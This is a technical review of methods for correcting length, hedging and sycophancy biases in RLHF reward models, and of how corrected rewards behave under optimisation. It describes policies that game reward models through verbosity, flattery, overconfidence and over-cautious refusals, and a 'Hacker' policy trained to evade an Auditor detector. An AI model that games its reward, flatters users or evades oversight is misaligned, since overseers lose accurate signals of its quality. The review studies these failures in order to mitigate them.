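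Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues describe this as non-inferior to the original, but their margin allowed a loss of up to five points, and AllenAI lost 1.9. It is also unclear whether the correction helps newer models outside mathematics. On RewardBench 2, it raised the correlation between AllenAI's scores and response length from 0.37 to 0.44. That could mean the model now correctly rewards useful detail, or that a probe built on mathematics has added a length bias in other domains.

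For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built new probes from the two longest and two shortest of 64 answers to each prompt. Using these probes reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-controlled win rate of answers selected by best-of-64 for four of the five reward models. The probes didn't hold content fixed, so using them may also have removed some preference for useful detail. On mathematics, best-of-64 accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

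Projection also weakened the bias against hedging. After the correction, the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the hedged version of a wrong mathematics answer 60% of the time, up from 0.7%. The best projection strength can vary between models, though. When Fein and colleagues attached confidence labels to answers, full projection raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork's Qwen3-8B version, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Llama-based version.

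The projection worked much less well for sycophancy. On the BigBench questions, it reduced how often Skywork's Qwen3-8B version switched from a correct answer to agree with the user, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model switched from a wrong answer when the user corrected it, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On mathematics, AllenAI's model became more likely to agree with a mistaken user and far less likely to agree with a correct one. Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is too entangled with useful information to be removed with one linear direction.

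Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had earlier tried a different linear correction for sycophancy, which Lamparth and colleagues group with other methods that estimate a reward model's reliance on a feature and subtract it. A linear probe detects sycophancy in the reward model's representation, and its output $s(x,y)$ becomes a penalty:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

If $\lambda$ were too large, the reward model would favour answers that contradict the user. Even with a well-chosen $\lambda$, the penalty depends on the probe distinguishing flattery from justified agreement. Fein and colleagues' results suggest this is difficult, because a probe for agreement also captures agreement with users who are right.

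### BiasReducer: choosing corrections for each dataset

All these corrections require someone to decide which bias to remove. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice, but only from a fixed list: length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use.

BiasReducer first trains an encoder on differences between the representations of chosen and rejected answers. For each attribute, one coordinate of the encoder learns to track natural variation, such as differences in word count, and to respond correctly to controlled rewrites. The method then finds the direction $C_a$ in which the reward model's representation varies with attribute $a$, and edits the weights $w$ of the final layer:

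$$w_a = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C_a}{C_a^{\top}C_a}\,C_a$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and a linear final layer, this gives the same rewards as projecting $C_a$ out of the representation. BiasReducer differs from Fein and colleagues' method in how it finds the direction and sets the strength. It picks the $\lambda$ that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference data by more than a fixed amount.

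For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly each varies with the reward and by how much its edit would change the scores. It then combines the edits for the highest-ranked attributes. This step uses no preference labels, so it can't separate biases from attributes that should affect the reward. If confident answers in a dataset are usually correct, a good reward model's scores will also vary with confidence, and BiasReducer may remove that useful pattern.

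Liu, Miao and colleagues tested it on five reward models. One of the three test sets was JudgeBiasBench, from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which had found that even strong reward models and language-model judges remain susceptible to several biases. They built another, Arena-StyleConflict, from human preference data. Average accuracies were as follows:

| Test set | Original | Fine-tuned with RRM's procedure | BiasReducer |
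|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

These are large gains for a method that edits only the final layer. But a reward model that simply scored plain answers higher after the edit would also improve on RM-Bench's hard pairs. The limit on lost accuracy makes a severe overcorrection less likely, but accuracy on the easy pairs would be a better check. Choosing a single edit for each dataset gained 15.7 points on Arena-StyleConflict, compared with 10.1 for always using the edit that did best on the original preference data. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, the fixed edit gained slightly more, 6.6 points compared with 6.2.

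Liu, Miao and colleagues also used GRPO to train two policies against a Mistral-7B reward model, before and after editing it. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the answers, with lower sycophancy scores being better:

| Policy | Training reward | Quality (1–10) | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (starting model) | 4.24 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.08 | 331 |
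| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (starting model) | 3.85 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both policies wrote shorter and less sycophantic answers with the edited reward than with the original, and the judge rated Qwen's answers as better and Llama's as about equal in quality. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on labelled pairs. However, the Mistral reward model had gained more from BiasReducer than the other four on both Arena-StyleConflict and JudgeBiasBench, so policies may benefit less with other reward models.

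## What policies do after length has been corrected

BiasReducer's edited rewards made two policies less sycophantic, but sycophancy was one of the biases it was meant to correct. A correction aimed only at length could change other behaviour unintentionally. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution if the policy moves towards another bias and true reward doesn't improve, and overcorrection if true reward falls without such a move. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure more than answer length.

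### Twelve training runs with a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues ran such a test with the simplest correction, a fixed penalty per token. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The rewards came from Skywork's Llama-based reward model, which strongly disfavours hedging. The policy received

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

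where $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer. They used $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. At $\lambda = 8$, an extra 50 tokens cost 4 points, which is more than this reward model's average bonus for invented details.

They then asked each policy 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten confidence bands. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means stated confidence doesn't help separate correct answers from wrong ones. Brackets show 95% intervals.

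| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
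| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 (0.71–0.74) | 0.71 (0.67–0.74) | 0.65 (0.62–0.69) |
| Correct answers dropped when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

With the strongest length penalty, answers were 17% shorter than without one, and trivia accuracy fell by 15 points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not reflect this loss. Training without a penalty left accuracy and calibration about where they were, so RLHF alone did not cause the damage. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty made the policy replace its length bias with overconfidence, a harmful case of bias substitution.

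Their explanation is that hedges take up tokens. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens long, so at $\lambda = 8$ the length penalty subtracts roughly 0.7 points for it, on top of whatever the reward model itself deducts for hedging. The reward model stayed frozen, so its preference for confident answers was the same in all twelve runs, and the penalty only added to the deduction for hedging.

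This explains the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy, since dropping a hedge doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The fall in accuracy is also larger. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. The case for substitution over overcorrection therefore rests on a four-point rise in stated confidence. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether the policy earned more reward by sounding confident. They also didn't count refusals, which would score as wrong answers, though they think an increase in refusals is unlikely.

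The interval for trivia accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ runs from 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per run, the random choice of questions would move a single run's score by only about three points either way, so the four runs must have differed a lot. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but its size is not well established.

Sycophancy showed no consistent trend. Lamparth and colleagues measured it by how often the policy gave up a correct answer after the user questioned it. The starting model already did this 65% of the time, which limited how much the rate could rise.

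### Whether the penalty was simply too strong

Another possible explanation is that $\lambda = 8$ was too large. At $\lambda = 4$, answers averaged 188 tokens, close to the starting model's 192, so the penalty roughly cancelled the growth from training. Its effects on accuracy and calibration were within the noise. Clear damage appeared only when the penalty made answers 11% shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues interpret $\lambda = 4$ as an intermediate stage that four seeds were too few to confirm, but the results are also consistent with a penalty that does little harm until it shortens answers below their original length.

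This reward model also had little length bias to correct. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length among answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt. The training runs capped answers at 256 tokens, which further limited how much they could grow. Lamparth and colleagues chose the penalty strengths by hand, whereas several published corrections estimate how much the reward depends on length.

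They propose applying the correction at several partial strengths, which could settle such cases. If some partial strength gives a higher true reward than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removes something useful at any strength. In these runs, the half-strength penalty gave 52% on TriviaQA against 56% without a penalty, which doesn't suggest that a milder penalty would have helped. But the runs tested only one intermediate strength, and trivia accuracy is a poor measure here because unpenalised training hadn't lowered it, leaving no damage for a mild penalty to repair. Ratings of the policies' ordinary answers would have been more informative, but the study doesn't report any.

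The two explanations are compatible, because a penalty can be too strong and also cause substitution. The runs show that a length correction can damage factual accuracy while the two most obvious checks, answer length and a multiple-choice benchmark, both look fine. They don't show that a correction of the right size would do the same. Lamparth and colleagues used one dataset, one reward model and one starting policy, and a single judge model graded the answers behind all three trivia measures. They did not train a policy with ODIN, balanced data or a causal penalty.

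Other experiments with plain penalties give some support. Lamparth and colleagues report that Miao and colleagues found over-cautious refusals after PPO with a similar penalty. They also describe work by Park and colleagues, who added a length penalty to DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, the policy's win rate as judged by GPT-4 fell from about 56% to about 45% at one setting of $\beta$, with little change elsewhere. GPT-4 may have preferred the longer summaries for their length, so this is weaker evidence of a real loss than a fall in factual accuracy. More usefully, Park and colleagues also found that in 11 of 12 penalised settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the trained model's implicit reward on its own answers. This is the reward that DPO's policy would be optimal for, so the penalty had shortened the answers without removing the dependence on length.

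### How a correlation can vanish and leave the bias in place

Published corrections are more careful than a hand-picked penalty, but many of them aim at a correlation calculated over answers to different prompts. Best-of-N and GRPO only ever compare answers to the same prompt. ODIN still favoured longer answers within prompts after such a correction. In this example, the correction reverses the preference:

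| Prompt | Words | Original score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A | 200 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 400 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 500 | 2.4 | 0.4 |

The original scores have a correlation of 0.97 with length. The best-fitting straight line rises by 0.4 per 100 words, and subtracting it brings the correlation to zero. But most of that slope came from the difference between the prompts, because answers to prompt B were longer and scored higher. Within each prompt, an extra 100 words raised the original score by only 0.1. After the correction, they lower it by 0.3, so a slight bias toward longer answers has become a stronger bias toward shorter ones.

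The error can also go the other way. If harder mathematics problems have longer solutions and lower scores, the fitted line slopes downwards. Subtracting it gives long solutions a bonus, even if length had no effect on the reward model's scores within each problem.

### Two published corrections under best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues measured this effect on the five released reward models that Fein and colleagues had audited. They sampled 64 answers to each prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and used each reward model to select one, with and without a correction. They tested two corrections, the length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* and the probe from Fein and colleagues, and fitted both on prompts that were not used for testing.

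On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation, but the average size of the correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. In the table, a win rate above 50% means the judge, after adjusting for length, preferred the answers chosen with the corrected reward.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After curve | After probe | Win rate, curve | Win rate, probe |
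|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama-3.1-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve reversed the sign of the correlation for all three Skywork models. It significantly lowered the win rate for two of the five reward models, raised it for two, and made no clear difference for the fifth. The probe brought every correlation closer to zero without changing its sign.

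None of the curve's effects is large, and the length-controlled win rate shifts somewhat with answer length. The within-prompt correlation is also a poor guide to quality in this table. The smallest Skywork model ended with the strongest preference for short answers, yet its chosen answers improved. AllenAI's model had almost no correlation after the probe, but it had the biggest loss. It was the only one of the five that didn't initially prefer longer answers, so the correction may have removed mostly useful information.

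The curve did less well on grade-school mathematics. All five reward models ended with a positive correlation within prompts, and for the four newer models it was larger than before. One would expect this if harder problems drew longer solutions and lower scores, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The curve lowered the accuracy of the solutions chosen with AllenAI's model from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed accuracy by less than a percentage point with the others. The probe raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and made almost no difference to the newer models.

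Lamparth and colleagues applied the curve at a single strength, without tuning it. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* did the same, but reported its best RewardBench results at a higher strength. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't measure confidence or sycophancy in the chosen answers. The data therefore can't show whether the losses came from overcorrection or from substitution.

### Which way sycophancy would move

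A length correction is more likely to affect sycophancy if reward models represent length and sycophancy in similar ways. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found evidence that they do. They trained one policy, the Hacker, to earn high scores from a frozen reward model and to escape detection by a small classifier, the Auditor. The Auditor learned to recognise the Hacker's answers from the reward model's internal representation. They then trained a new policy, using the Auditor to reduce the reward for any answer it classified as exploitative.

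An Auditor trained on sycophancy could detect exploitative verbosity, and one trained on verbosity could detect sycophancy, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Auditors did only slightly better on the bias they were trained on, at about 0.8. Transfer between either of these biases and cheating on coding tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. Using an Auditor during policy training also reduced the bias it wasn't trained on. A verbosity Auditor cut the sycophancy rate from 72.4% under ordinary PPO to 42.1%, and a sycophancy Auditor cut average length from 347 tokens to 178.

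The genuine examples came from a preference dataset and the exploitative ones from a policy under heavy optimisation, so some of this transfer may occur because the Auditor detects over-optimised text of any kind. The weak transfer to coding suggests that this isn't the full explanation.

If sycophancy and verbosity do have overlapping representations, suppressing the shared part should reduce both, as Beigi and colleagues observed. But penalising each token leaves the shared part as well rewarded as before, and a policy that can no longer gain reward from length might turn to flattery instead.

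The direction of the link between length and sycophancy isn't settled either. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster anyway were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after adjusting for differences between models and posts. If that pattern held during training, pressure for shorter answers would favour sycophancy. But when the same models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with length. These are correlations in finished models, and sycophancy did not change consistently in the GRPO runs, which did apply pressure for shorter answers.

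### A precedent from image classification

Image classifiers have a similar problem with shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in training but not in use. If most photographs of boats in a training set show open water and also carry a certain watermark, a classifier that can no longer use the water may rely more on the watermark. Li and colleagues documented this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). According to Lamparth and colleagues, correcting for one labelled shortcut made classifiers rely more on an unlabelled one than ordinary training did.

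It is unclear how often to expect this. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that there is no theory of when correcting one shortcut amplifies another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, leaves measuring how shortcuts affect one another to future research. Another survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), notes that the usual evaluations confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcut, not that it has learned anything meaningful instead.

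The precedent applies most directly to methods that retrain the reward model, such as ODIN or length-balanced data, because a retrained network can learn to rely on another cue. The reward model never changed in the GRPO runs, so any substitution of one cue for another happened in the policy.

Lamparth and colleagues describe one experiment in which retraining had a side effect. Wang and colleagues reweighted preference pairs to improve a Gemma reward model's results on RM-Bench, but its accuracy on the easy version of one safety test fell by 44 points. They traced the fall to the reduced influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. The new reward model apparently scored refusals of harmless requests too highly, though nobody trained a policy with it to see whether the policy would learn to refuse such requests.

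### Setting the side effects against the gains

Despite these warnings, many papers report better policies. ODIN, RRM, FiMi-RM and counterfactual pairs all raised length-controlled win rates in at least one study. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reported gains of about 9.5 points for DPO with two versions of Llama-3-8B and about 7 points with two of Gemma-2-9B. These gains are far larger than any effect of the same correction in the best-of-64 test. The correction may help more with DPO, or with the older reward models used in that paper. Stronger length bias alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because DeBERTa had the strongest length bias in the best-of-64 test and gained only 0.4 points.

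The gains and the side effects can both be real, since they come from different measurements. A judge that compares two answers to a general request will rarely detect that a policy has become worse at trivia or states its confidence less accurately. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases. Twelve reported a better policy but didn't measure enough other biases to rule out substitution. In five, true reward appeared to fall in at least one setting. The other thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. None of the 30 measured the resulting policy's confidence.

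The side effects that researchers recorded were mostly small. In best-of-N sampling, selecting answers with CROME led to refusals of harmless prompts between 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points more often than selecting them with the ordinary reward model. ODIN's policy scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA than an ordinary policy with answers of the same length. This is weak evidence against a large loss of factual accuracy, though the test didn't measure how confident the policy was.

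Beigi and colleagues also used ODIN as a baseline. With Llama-2-7B, its policy gave in to a user's disagreement 52.3% of the time, compared with 71.8% for ordinary PPO. They don't specify whether ODIN's second output targeted length or sycophancy. If it captured only length, the result would be good evidence against substitution. No published experiment appears to have trained a policy with ODIN or a causal penalty aimed at length and then measured its confidence, sycophancy and factual accuracy together.

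## Whether the corrected reward still fails under stronger optimisation

The GRPO runs with a length penalty measured side effects at one level of training, so they don't show how a correction affects overoptimisation, in which true reward peaks and then falls as training continues. A correction might delay the peak or prevent the fall altogether. It might also change how large the reward model's errors get on very unusual answers, which affects how much protection a KL penalty gives. A delayed peak is the easiest of these effects to demonstrate, but it doesn't rule out a later fall in true reward.

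Lamparth and colleagues distinguish overoptimisation from bias substitution. Overoptimisation comes from optimising a fixed proxy too strongly, whereas correcting the reward can cause substitution even under moderate optimisation.

### How far a correction moves the peak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled comparisons, and other reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised against the learned models and used the gold model to score the results. They measured the distance from the reference policy as the square root of the KL divergence, $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

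$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ describes how much true reward the optimisation gains at first, and $b$ describes how quickly the errors reduce that gain.

For best-of-N, true reward peaks at $a^2/4b$, where $d = a/2b$ and the slope $a - 2bd$ is zero. If a correction cuts $b$ by a quarter and leaves $a$ unchanged, the peak is a third higher and a third further out in $d$. The table shows this calculation for $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, using the standard best-of-N formula, $D_{\text{KL}} = \log N - (N-1)/N$.

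| | Before correction ($b = 0.3$) | After correction ($b = 0.225$) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 1.67 | 2.22 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| $N$ at the peak | 43 | 379 |
| True reward at the peak | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| True reward at $N = 405$ | 0.74 | 1.11 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 11.1 | 19.8 |

Both rewards' curves have the same shape, and the corrected reward would also start to fail once $N$ grew much beyond 405. An experiment that stopped at $N = 405$ would find that only the ordinary reward had broken down.

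Length is partly informative, so a correction may also reduce $a$. If $a$ drops by a tenth while $b$ drops by a quarter, the peak is only 20% further out and only 8% higher. In the example, the corrected reward would do worse than the original up to about $N = 15$ and better after that. Two studies of the same correction could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they used different values of $N$.

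In reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, so a change in $b$ can matter much more. If $a = 3b$, cutting $b$ by a quarter moves the peak from $d = 7.4$ to $d = 20.1$ and roughly doubles its height. For any $b$ above zero, the curve still eventually turns down.

Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton give reason to doubt that removing length bias would bring $b$ to zero. The same gold model labelled the training data and scored the final outputs, so the labels contained no rater bias that the final scores would penalise. The learned reward models still failed because they were imperfect copies of the gold model. The usual explanation, given in Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking, is that strong optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. A reward model with no length bias can still misjudge those outputs.

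These curves were fitted to models from 2022, over the range the researchers tested. They are useful for thinking about what a correction could do, but not reliable for exact predictions about current models.

### Errors on extreme answers

A fitted curve is weak evidence of what happens far outside its range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by looking at the tail of the reward model's error, which describes how quickly large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a normal or exponential one, the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks at least exponentially as $t$ grows, while in a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly than that.

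Suppose the error has a heavy tail, exceeding $t$ in a fraction $1/t^2$ of the reference policy's answers. A policy could put 1% of its probability on answers with errors above 10,000 and otherwise behave like the reference policy. This raises its average proxy reward by about 100, at a KL divergence of only 0.13. Putting 0.1% of its probability on answers with errors above 1,000,000 raises the average by about 1,000, and the KL divergence falls to 0.02. The average proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the KL penalty shrinks towards zero, but true reward barely changes because almost all the policy's answers are the same as before.

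With a light tail, this trick requires a much larger KL divergence. If the share of answers with an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$, putting 1% of the probability on errors above 10,000 would require a KL divergence of about 100 instead of 0.13. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the reference policy, despite the KL penalty. When the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward.

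A length correction helps with the heavy-tailed problem only if length causes the tail. That seems unlikely for a bonus that grows in proportion to length, because developers cap the length of answers. At 0.4 points per 100 words and a limit of 1,000 words, the bonus cannot exceed 4 points. If the extreme errors come from strange strings of tokens or invented details, subtracting the length bonus does not remove them.

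Kwa and colleagues also adapted a discrete search method to measure the tails of real reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring about the catastrophic case, but they warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. No published study appears to have compared a reward model's tails before and after a length correction.

Light-tailed errors don't rule out ordinary overoptimisation, because real errors are not independent of quality. If answers improve up to 300 words and then get worse, but the reward keeps rising with length, a policy optimised hard enough will pass 300 words, however light the error's tail is. A length correction could remove the cause of this decline, and true reward would then fall only if the policy exploited some other error.

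### When a weaker push looks like a better reward

Corrections usually change the spread of the scores as well as their ranking. Doubling every score acts like halving the KL weight $\beta$, so reducing the spread from 1 to 0.8 weakens the optimisation pressure about as much as raising $\beta$ by 25%.

A drop of this size is realistic. If score and length have a correlation of $\rho$ among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the best-fitting straight line multiplies the spread of scores by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. A correlation of 0.6 gives a factor of 0.8. The correlation of 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues measured on WebGPT would give 0.69, equivalent to raising the KL weight by 44%. For the Skywork model in the GRPO runs, whose correlation was 0.13, the spread would shrink by less than 1%.

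Weaker optimisation can raise true reward by itself. If the scores are normally distributed under the reference policy, the optimal policy's distance from it is proportional to the spread of the scores divided by $\beta$. On the uncorrected curve from the table, true reward peaks at 0.83 when $d = 1.67$, and a $\beta$ that takes the policy to $d = 2.08$ gives 0.78. Multiplying every score by 0.8 brings the policy back to the peak. The scaled reward model has the same errors and ranks every answer in the same order, but an experimenter who kept $\beta$ fixed would see an improvement.

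A penalty that is much too strong can instead widen the spread of the scores by adding a large length-related term, so the policy may move further than it did without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues advise researchers to report the scale of the reward before and after a correction, and describe a version of the correction that restores the original scale. They also recommend testing with at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same corrected reward can help one policy and harm another.

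When reward scores aren't normalised, a plot of true reward against training steps can't distinguish a better reward from weaker optimisation. Plotting true reward against KL divergence, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did, avoids this problem because it compares policies that have moved equally far from the initial policy. Best-of-N also avoids it because only the ranking of the answers matters. Normalising the scores during reinforcement learning removes most of the problem, and Bu and colleagues did this when they compared ODIN with length balancing.

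### Corrected rewards as optimisation increases

ODIN's plots show win scores against answer length, not against the amount of optimisation, so we can't tell from them whether its reward fails later than an ordinary one. The most direct evidence on a length correction comes from Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained a policy using PPO with a length penalty. The policy's performance still declined late in training, and it began to refuse requests over-cautiously. Lamparth and colleagues cite this as reward hacking that persists despite a length penalty. The penalty may still have delayed the decline.

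Other optimisation curves come from methods that don't name a bias in advance. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, introduced a reward model called BNRM. Yang and colleagues tracked policies trained with CausalRM and with InfoRM, an earlier method from Miao and colleagues. InfoRM passes the reward model's representation through a bottleneck that limits its information, in the hope of keeping only what matters for preferences. CausalRM adds a second, non-causal set of variables to this design.

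| Reward model | Optimisation | Measure of true reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNRM | Best-of-N up to N = 405, a KL divergence of 5 | A Mistral-7B reward model | No breakdown, unlike the ordinary reward model |
| CausalRM, mathematics | One epoch of PPO | Accuracy of final answers | No decline, unlike the ordinary reward model |
| CausalRM, dialogue | One epoch of PPO | Qwen3-Max, against the starting model | Sustained improvement, steadier than with the other reward models |
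| InfoRM, mathematics | One epoch of PPO | Accuracy of final answers | Steep decline |

#### BNRM

BNRM describes each answer with 1,024 features that can't be negative, collected in a vector $\theta$. A second non-negative vector $\Phi$ holds one weight per feature and is the same for all answers. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = \theta^{\top}\Phi$$

BNRM treats both vectors as uncertain, with priors that favour values near zero. Each answer should then activate only a few features, and misleading features should end up with weights close to zero. As with CausalRM, the training objective does not specify which features are spurious.

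Some questionable features kept large weights. Duan and colleagues had GPT-5 interpret some of the 20 features with the largest weights. One responded to step-by-step formatting more than to factual depth or correctness. Another responded to poor handling of safety, including a refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon. Since neither feature activations nor weights can be negative, activating this feature always adds to the reward, although an answer that activates it may lose reward on other features.

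In the best-of-N test, Duan and colleagues sampled answers to 1,000 prompts from two small Gemma models. With Gemma-2-2B, the proxy scores of all the reward models rose with N, and the ordinary reward model gave the highest scores. The Mistral judge reversed the order, scoring BNRM's selections highest and the ordinary model's lowest. Duan and colleagues describe this as reward hacking that affected the ordinary model but not BNRM. A difference in score spread can't explain which answers were selected, because best-of-N depends only on how each reward model ranks them.

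The judge is a weaker part of the evidence because it was trained on Unified-Feedback, the same collection that supplied the 40,000 training comparisons for the reward models under test. If that collection is biased towards long or heavily formatted answers, the judge may have the same bias and fail to detect when a policy exploits it. The range of KL divergence tested is also short. In the worked example, a KL divergence of 5 was just enough to reach the corrected reward's peak. Testing up to a KL divergence of 10 would require about 60,000 answers per prompt.

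BNRM still favours elaborate answers. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123, but accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, well below chance. A policy under stronger optimisation could presumably still gain reward from style.

Duan and colleagues also argue from theory, adapting a bound on generalisation error that becomes tighter when fewer features are active. Such a bound limits average error, whereas optimisation pushes a policy towards the answers on which the reward is most wrong. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Fluri and colleagues showing that a small expected error in the reward model does not, in general, guarantee a good policy.

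PPO training gave less clear results than the best-of-N test. Duan and colleagues trained two Llama-based policies with BNRM for one epoch and report average gains over the starting models of 12.2 and 6.6 points on eight benchmarks, but the starting models' printed averages don't match their individual scores. If the starting averages are recalculated from those scores, the first policy improved from 67.5% to 75.0% and the second from 62.1% to 62.3%. Training the second policy with the Skywork reward model from which BNRM was fine-tuned gave a slightly higher average of 62.8%.

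Nearly all of the first policy's gain came from two benchmarks. Its score rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, a reading test. Training on preferences is unlikely to have taught the model that many new facts, so the gain more plausibly came from a change in how it formatted its answers. Two human experts preferred this policy to its starting model, choosing it in 51% of comparisons and the starting model in 31%, but they judged only 50 pairs each. These results also come from the end of training, so they don't show whether true reward had already peaked.

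#### CausalRM and InfoRM

The mathematics experiment has a much better measure of true reward, because a correct final answer is correct at any length. Yang and colleagues plotted accuracy and predicted reward throughout PPO training. Accuracy fell to varying degrees with the ordinary reward model and the other baselines while their predicted rewards stayed high. With CausalRM, the two kept moving together. At the end of training, average accuracy on problems like those in the training data was as follows:

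| Policy | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4% | 53.3% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary reward model | 85.5% | 50.1% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 71.0% | 24.9% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM | 91.8% | 56.1% | 74.0% |

On average, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model lost some of its earlier gain but still finished slightly ahead of the starting model. On the harder MATH problems, however, it finished three points below the starting model.

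Yang and colleagues normalised rewards during PPO, so a difference in score spread is less likely to explain CausalRM's advantage. But they plotted accuracy against training progress, not KL divergence. If CausalRM's policy moved away from the starting model more slowly, it might not yet have reached its peak accuracy. Its accuracy did not decline over one epoch, but that could mean either that the peak comes later or that there is no peak.

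InfoRM's collapse was unusual because, as training went on, its policy often gave incomplete solutions and left out the box for the final answer, so the grader had no answer to mark. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore reflect missing formatting more than worse reasoning. The reward still failed seriously, since it should have penalised incomplete solutions, but a length correction is not designed to catch this kind of failure.

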